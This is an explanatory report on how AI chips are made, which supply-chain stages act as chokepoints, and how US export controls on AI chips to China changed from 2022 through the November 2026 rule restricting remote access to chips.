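# AI Chip Supply Chains and the Effect of Export Restrictions on AI Development

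## How AI chips are made and why so few firms can make them

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. The companies that develop advanced AI buy or rent hundreds of thousands of them. A handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control the hardest steps in making them. Since October 2022 the United States has used that position to restrict exports of the best chips, and of the machines that make them, mainly to slow AI development in China. It has rewritten the rules almost every year, most recently in November 2026, and experts still disagree about how much difference the rules make. The policy depends on a country being unable to replace these suppliers quickly once it is cut off, which is truer of some manufacturing steps than others.

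### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw video-game images, which requires repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. Running an AI model is similarly repetitive. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and the computer multiplies grids of these numbers by grids that represent the input. An ordinary processor (a CPU) does a few of these multiplications at a time, while a GPU does thousands at once.

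*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, adapted its chips to this work. In 2017 it added circuits called Tensor Cores. Each of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, has doubled every 1.43 years, while the rate at which data reaches the processor from the memory beside it has doubled only about every 3.3 years. Money spent on a processor is wasted while it waits for data, so the memory in an AI chip now matters as much as the circuits that do the calculations.

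Training builds a model by processing huge amounts of text or images and adjusting the model's parameters along the way. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, making it one of the largest training runs on public record. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to do that much computation, and 100,000 of them would need two months. At 30% of full speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve, 100,000 H100s would need more than six months.

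Each of those chips handles part of the job, and they must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave all of them idle. Nvidia's linking technology, NVLink, can move 900 gigabytes a second per chip, against 64 for the common PCIe 4.0 standard, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Manufacturers now sell the chips already linked together. AMD's Helios system links 72 GPUs, and Google's Ironwood chips come in pods of 9,216.

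Inference, which means running the finished model for users, also needs groups of chips, in this case because large models don't fit in one chip's memory. One version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 397 gigabytes, more than the 288 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's B300. Even one copy therefore needs more than one chip, and a popular service runs many copies.

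The final training run of a released model is the best-known use of compute (the amount of calculation available to a developer), but it accounts for a small part of research spending on compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of that. The paper gives similar proportions for two much smaller Chinese developers that had just published accounts in order to list their shares: 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. The rest went on smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. The MiniMax figure depends on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without it. These figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account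 for a larger share of the computation because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, a developer short of chips has to give up experiments as well as big training runs, and it needs additional compute to run models for customers.

Analysts convert the world's mixed stock of AI chips into H100-equivalents so that they can be compared. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and links between chips, so it overstates the performance of a chip that is weak in either. By this measure, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the computing power of the chips sold each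 quarter doubles every nine months.

### Following a chip from design to data centre

Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories that make them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026. Three other American companies followed, Google with 25.4%, Amazon with 4.6% and AMD with 4.1%, while China's Huawei had 3.2%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* reports these estimates and warns that they are uncertain.

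A company new to chip design needs hundreds of specialised engineers and several years, but rich customers can hire help. Google decides the overall architecture of its TPUs, and the American firm Broadcom turns that into a physical layout and places the factory orders, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's prices give customers a reason to develop their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market to fall to 33.1% in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, though it counts chips and not computing power. An analysis by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest also suggests that Nvidia's share will fall. Nvidia has 28% of the capacity in the computing deals that leading AI developers have announced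 for 2026 and after, Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports, but these are plans, and many of the data centres do not exist yet.

AI chips have billions of transistors, too many to lay out by hand, so designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. For the most advanced chips, nearly all of it comes from three suppliers: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. The software must closely match a factory's manufacturing process, so suppliers work with manufacturers for years before a new process opens to customers. A new supplier would first have to persuade a leading manufacturer to share confidential details of its process.

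The factory then prints the design onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time, using light and a patterned mask. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres, while EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb light that short, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, though two Japanese firms, Nikon and Canon, still sell the older kind. ASML gets its EUV mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German, so a rival would have to match these suppliers as well as ASML itself. Development of EUV machines began in the 1990s, but chipmakers did not use them in mass production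 until about 2019.

Lithography also limits the size of a chip, because a machine can expose only a small patch of the wafer at once. Nvidia reached that limit, and since 2024 it has built its top GPUs from two pieces of silicon, or dies, joined together.

Foundries are companies that manufacture chips designed by other firms, and Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. It took 72.5% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That revenue includes simple chips for cars and televisions. For the advanced processes used to make AI chips, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Samsung and the American firm Intel both brought chips made on 2-nanometre processes, the newest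 generation, to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. Three firms can therefore make leading-edge chips, but Samsung and Intel do little of the world's AI business.

A new chipmaker needs manufacturing experience as well as money. A plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and its engineers then have to process many wafers to find the settings at which most chips work. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Blablová and Rahman put the yield on a 7-nanometre process at about 90% for TSMC and under 50% for SMIC, which has to work without EUV. At a 50% yield, the revenue from each working chip also has to cover the cost of making a defective one.

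The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 12% of TSMC's advanced output in 2025, Epoch AI estimates. The rest went into phones, computers and other products, so an AI chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker. That is getting harder because TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines were fully booked by mid-2026, according to TrendForce.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

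The memory beside the processor, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is a tighter constraint. It consists of ordinary working memory (DRAM) chips stacked on top of each other, with thousands of tiny connections running vertically through the stack. Three companies make almost all of it. South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64%.

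Even these three have to pass a new test with each generation, because a chip designer won't approve a stack until it works flawlessly with the processor next to it. SK Hynix, the market leader, ran into synchronisation problems with the latest version, HBM4, and mass production slipped to the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) records that Samsung passed first. A company new to HBM faces the same test without a decade of experience with earlier generations. China's CXMT held 9% of the ordinary DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM figures.

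HBM is in severely short supply. To make more of it, manufacturers moved production lines away from conventional DRAM, which then ran short too.

 

Analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expect SK Hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise 265% in 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, 369% higher than a year before, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices, since shipments grew only about 4% from the previous quarter. 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects contract prices, including those for HBM, to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter. The main new factories will not start production until 2028. Some customers have reportedly offered to buy EUV machines for SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing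 the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the big American designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, compared with 13–14% for processor dies.

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. Packaging held back the whole industry in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC responded by expanding its capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Even so, Nvidia alone booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, about a full year's output at the late-2025 rate, according to a DigiTimes report relayed by Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.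 Intel offers an alternative, EMIB, which Google will reportedly use for a coming TPU.

More firms can do the work that comes after packaging. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn in Taiwan assemble AI servers, as do Dell, Supermicro and Celestica in North America. The work is demanding, since one rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs sells for around $3 million, but a competent electronics manufacturer can learn it.

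The racks go into data centres, which are hard to build because they need so much money and electricity. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in its published summary is at New Carlisle, built by Amazon for the AI developer Anthropic. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a developer can use a chip without possessing it.

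### Which stages are chokepoints

A stage of the supply chain is a chokepoint if few suppliers can do it, buyers have no close substitute, and a newcomer would need a long time to replicate it. If any of these conditions is missing, controlling that stage gives a government much less leverage.

| Stage | Few suppliers | No close substitute | Long to replicate | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Partly | No | Partly | No |
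| Design software | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but easy to copy |
| EUV lithography | Yes, one | Yes, for the finest patterns | Yes | Yes, the strongest |
| Advanced fabrication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | Yes | Partly | Partly | For now |
| Server assembly | No | No | No | No |
| Data centres | No | No | No | No |

Chip design is less of a barrier than Nvidia's fame suggests. Huawei can design a respectable AI chip but struggles to get one made in quantity. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips is therefore effective mainly because the buyer cannot have its own design made by TSMC instead.

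Chokepoints are different from bottlenecks, which are whatever limits output in a given year. Packaging was a bottleneck until TSMC expanded, and memory is one now. EUV machines attract less attention in a shortage, but they are the hardest item on the list to replace. Whether an item has a substitute is also a matter of degree. A factory can print fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, though this adds steps and spoils more chips. A commercial firm would not accept the extra expense, but a government that wants the chips badly enough can pay it.

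Most of the strong chokepoints lie outside the United States. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the two biggest HBM makers are Korean. To restrict these companies' exports, Washington has to persuade their governments or claim authority over foreign products that depend on American technology.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia's software also protects it from competitors. Programmers use its CUDA platform to run code on its GPUs, and since 2007 CUDA has built up libraries, documentation and a very large number of experienced users. The popular tools for building AI models work with it reliably. A developer who moves to another chip may have to rewrite code, find new bugs and retune everything for speed. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, is not directly interchangeable with CUDA, although AMD supplies a tool that translates some of the code. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019,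 and Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that developers found it unstable and badly documented. Many Chinese teams therefore kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

This barrier looks weaker than it did. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that one AI developer told JPMorgan it now takes three days to get its models running on AMD GPUs, down from six to twelve months, because newer AI models do the engineering. That is a single account, and Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted in the Hindustan Times article, still calls switching slow and costly. But AI has become very good at writing code. If the account proves typical, CUDA will do less to protect Nvidia's sales and to hold back users of Chinese chips, though better software will not relieve a shortage of wafers or memory.

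### Why governments restrict chips and not something else

AI progress also depends on data, algorithms (the methods for training and running models) and skilled people. A government could try to restrict any of these, but they are harder to control than chips. Much training data comes from the public internet and costs almost nothing to copy. Algorithms leak through routes that Denain and Wu say include publications, rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves and training on its outputs. Just knowing that something is possible also tells a competitor where to look. A government can keep people out of a country or a job, but engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and foreign researchers who are turned away may go to the rival the government is worried about.

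AI chips are physical objects made in very few factories. They pass through customs, and nobody can duplicate them by copying a file. A large collection of chips needs a building and a power supply that are difficult to hide. Counts of chips are inexact, however, because companies seldom publish sales by model, and the high end of most Epoch AI estimates is about twice the low end. Single chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle, and people can rent chips remotely from another country without any shipment.

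Export restrictions are also more appealing because AI chip sales have grown so fast. The last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's AI compute even if no chip ever wore out. A country that stockpiled chips before a ban keeps them, but its share of the world's compute shrinks each quarter as others keep buying.

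## What the US rules restrict, and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

The United States controls the sale of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations usually require the seller to get a licence rather than forbidding the sale outright. BIS can change the policy by redefining which chips need a licence, by adding countries or customers to the licence requirement, or by approving more or fewer applications. Between 2022 and 2026 it used all of these methods, sometimes to tighten the policy and sometimes to loosen it.

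### How a licence requirement works

Each controlled product has a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090. The EAR set out which destinations each number needs a licence for. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Macau the same way.

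BIS applies a review standard to each licence application. Under a "presumption of approval", it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant makes an unusual case, which comes close to a ban. "Case-by-case" review gives BIS the most discretion. BIS can therefore allow exports of a chip while keeping it on the controlled list.

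BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send listed goods to these organisations, wherever they are based. The list names organisations individually, so a listed company can trade through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended that change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and it has since extended the suspension (PolicyRisk, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*, 2026).

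### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, but US export rules can still cover them because US jurisdiction extends beyond goods leaving the country. It covers American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods in which US content exceeds a set share, normally 25%, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covers some foreign goods with no American content. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that a foreign-made item can fall under this rule if it is the "direct product" of US software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment comes from US technology.

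TSMC needs a US licence to deliver an AI chip to the Chinese company that designed it if the chip is powerful enough to fall under 3A090. This applies even when no American company is a party to the sale and the chip never enters the United States, because TSMC's factory uses American machines and the Chinese engineers probably used American design software. A foundry that delivered such a chip without a licence would risk penalties and the loss of American suppliers it cannot do without.

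Each version of the rule specifies a kind of product and a kind of buyer, so BIS doesn't apply it to everything made using American tools, which would include most of the world's chips. BIS used one version against Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it added two more, for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and widened the version that applies to companies on the Entity List.

### October 2022: processing power and link speed

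BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. In a press release quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), BIS said the controls would restrict China's ability to produce advanced military systems (including weapons of mass destruction), make faster and more accurate military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. However, the controls covered a general-purpose technology, and nearly all the affected chips had civilian buyers.

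The package also covered chip manufacturing. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes licence requirements for goods going to advanced chip factories and supercomputers in China. It also describes a rule that barred "US persons", including American citizens and companies wherever they are, from supporting an advanced Chinese chip factory without a licence, even if every item involved was foreign.

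To decide which chips to restrict, BIS needed a measure of computing power that would work for any design. Its measure is now called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the current version, which is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

Chipmakers count a multiply-and-add step as two operations, so TPP can be calculated from a data sheet without the formula's factor of 2, by multiplying operations per second by bit length. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, but each counts for twice as much, so the TPP is the same. Without the bit length, the chip would score twice as high if its maker quoted the 8-bit speed instead of the 16-bit speed.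 If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of 600. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but had a link speed of 400, so it needed no licence. It then sold China the H800, which kept the H100's processing score of 15,800 but had a link speed of 400 instead of 900.

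Slower links between chips hold back large training runs, but engineers can reduce the traffic by dividing the work differently, and H800 buyers still got all the H100's processing power. For its first year, the rule hindered large Chinese training runs more than it limited the computing power that Chinese companies could buy.

### October 2023: performance density

BIS closed this gap a year later, in rules that mostly took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which immediately covered the A800 and H800.

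If BIS had limited only TPP, a company could also have divided a powerful chip into several weaker ones and sold them together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon made with modern transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching a large piece of silicon made with older ones. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut it into quarters, each would have a TPP of less than 4,000, but its density would still be 19.4.

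Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the exact limits. The stricter category, 3A090.a, contains chips with:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The category below it, 3A090.b, contains chips with:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

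A quarter of an H100 would fall under 3A090.a. A tenth of one would not, because its TPP would be just under 1,600. But a buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips to get the same computing power.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, around these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. A chip with that TPP needs no licence if its density is under 3.2, which requires at least 740 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and disabled most of its processing power, which gave the H20 a density of 2.9. The H20 therefore takes about as much foundry capacity as an H100 but has 15% of the TPP.

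BIS had set no limit on memory speed, though, and had just dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips. The H20 has the same link speed as the H100 and faster memory. A processor running a trained model spends much of its time waiting for data, so the H20 is far better at this work than one would expect from its TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
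|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

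The 2023 rules also covered many more buyers. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists more than 40 countries that needed licences for advanced chips, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Kazakhstan and Vietnam. BIS reviewed most applications from outside the embargoed group with a presumption of approval. The licences were mainly a way to find out who was buying, in case the chips went on to China.

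The rules also began to require a licence for chips sent anywhere in the world if they were for a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in an embargoed country or Macau. Alibaba, for example, could not avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. In 2025, when BIS withdrew other rules, doubts arose about whether this one still applied, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

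### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

By late 2024 BIS was describing its aims more broadly. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises the purpose of the December 2024 rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its efforts to build its own chip industry. These aims go well beyond keeping chips from the army, and they are harder to reconcile with each other, because a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has more reason to buy Huawei's.

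The December rules dealt with this by restricting inputs that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers needed, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the new category 3A090.c covered. BIS set a limit on how much data a stack can move per second for each square millimetre it occupies, and every HBM stack then in production exceeded it (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). The limit did not apply to stacks already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

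BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese, and wrote two more versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. One covers certain foreign-made machines going to embargoed countries or Macau, and the other covers machines for 16 listed organisations that BIS singled out for stricter treatment. BIS also abolished the 25% allowance for some equipment used to make advanced chips, so any American content brings that equipment under US law. It exempted companies based in some allied countries from parts of these rules.

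The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applied to foundries, which make chips from design files and may not know what a chip is for or who is really behind the order. It required them to presume that any processor made on an advanced production line was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the designer, or if a trusted factory or packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had too few transistors to be powerful.

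The other was the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy freely. Embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could import chips up to a national cap.

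Some purchases did not count towards the caps. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their restricted chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also controlled the export of model weights (a trained model's parameters) for the most advanced models whose weights are kept private. Without this control, a foreign user could benefit from American chips by getting a copy of the weights, even if no chips were shipped.

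Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration argued that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). The caps therefore never limited anyone's purchases, though buyers may have changed their plans during the four months when they expected the caps to apply.

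The controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force, and BIS published new guidance alongside the announcement. It warned that anyone anywhere who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risked breaking US law. BIS presumed that their manufacturer had used American technology without the necessary licence, and the EAR prohibits knowingly using or trading in illegally exported goods. BIS also warned suppliers that a data centre training AI models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible military use, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) does not describe any general ban on such training.

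### The H20 and H200 decisions

BIS can also restrict a product without publishing a rule, by writing to the company that sells it. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any other chip with the same memory or link speed, would need a licence for China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the published limits, which the letter did not change. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold under those licences.

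In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25% fee (Pillsbury, 2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needed a licence, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

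These limits fit two existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, and Nvidia's H200 is comfortably below both limits. Nvidia's next-generation B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and exceeds both. BIS had not previously included memory speed in a published limit for whole AI chips.

A seller had to meet several conditions to qualify for the easier review:

- China's purchases of a product could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States.
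- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips and confirm their performance.
- The seller had to show that exports would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
- The buyer had to check its own customers and keep banned organisations from using the chips, including over the internet.

The last condition is the hardest to verify. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that this condition applies to Chinese cloud companies that rent out computing power. BIS was relying on companies in China to check whether their customers had links to the Chinese military and to turn away those that did.

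The stated aim had changed again, and BIS now justified the sales by the need to preserve American technological superiority and leadership in AI. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia's chips and software are less likely to build up a rival. The 2022 and 2026 administrations both cited national security but reached opposite conclusions about the same class of chip.

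### November 2026: renting chips abroad

None of these rules clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting the use of chips it could not buy. It could, for example, pay a data centre in Malaysia for the use of thousands of H100s. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, which took effect three days later. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this wording suggests that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The rule's stated purpose, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US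 AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. That is the computing power of about 758 H100s. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed as a small order. At 30% of full speed, which is typical of training runs, 758 H100s would take 70 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. Smaller training runs would still be feasible. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million H800 hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which would take 758 H800s about five months.

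BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings. Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule either. It also covers customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

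Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The rules also cover chips already installed abroad. If an operator starts using them for more than the permitted amount of Chinese work, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Operators that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

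The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on shopping sites and social media. The operator must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify, so a Chinese social media company could rent chips to choose which videos its users see, but not to make the videos. This will be difficult to enforce because the same chips can do both jobs and an outsider sees little of what a customer runs on them.

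A separate rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each transaction, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American companies must still follow the limit on renting to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight also describe a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved organisations, although chips going there had needed a licence since 2023.

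BIS tightened the presumption it had introduced for foundries in January 2025. If a chip's designer comes from one of these five countries, or from a country that already needed licences, a foundry can no longer rely on most of the previously accepted assurances about the finished chip. BIS must now generally recognise the designer as "approved" or "authorized". If the designer has neither status, a foundry or packaging company also needs a licence to send a restricted AI chip anywhere in the world. Only companies from certain allied countries and Taiwan can be "authorized", so other designers, including Israeli ones, must apply for approval.

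The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The new policy is stricter in one respect, because it restricts the use of chips in allied countries that the Diffusion Rule had left almost entirely free. But unlike the Diffusion Rule, it does not limit how many chips a country such as India or Poland may buy for itself.

It is uncertain whether BIS has the authority to do all this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. BIS has long regulated exports according to their intended use, so its power over new shipments to data centres seems fairly secure. Its claim that using an installed chip to serve a new customer counts as a new transfer is more open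 to challenge.

BIS also said that part of the restriction was not new. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips that were "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS says this always included a Chinese company renting more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim, since BIS had said nothing so explicit while companies across Southeast Asia built data centres for Chinese customers. Under BIS's interpretation, the 2023 rule can apply even to data centres below the new threshold, such as one with 500 H100s where a Chinese company rents 400 of them.

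### Bills before Congress

BIS made all these changes by regulation and can reverse them the same way. Congress is now close to writing some of the restrictions into law. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to include three bills in the annual defence bill, giving them the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final version of this one.

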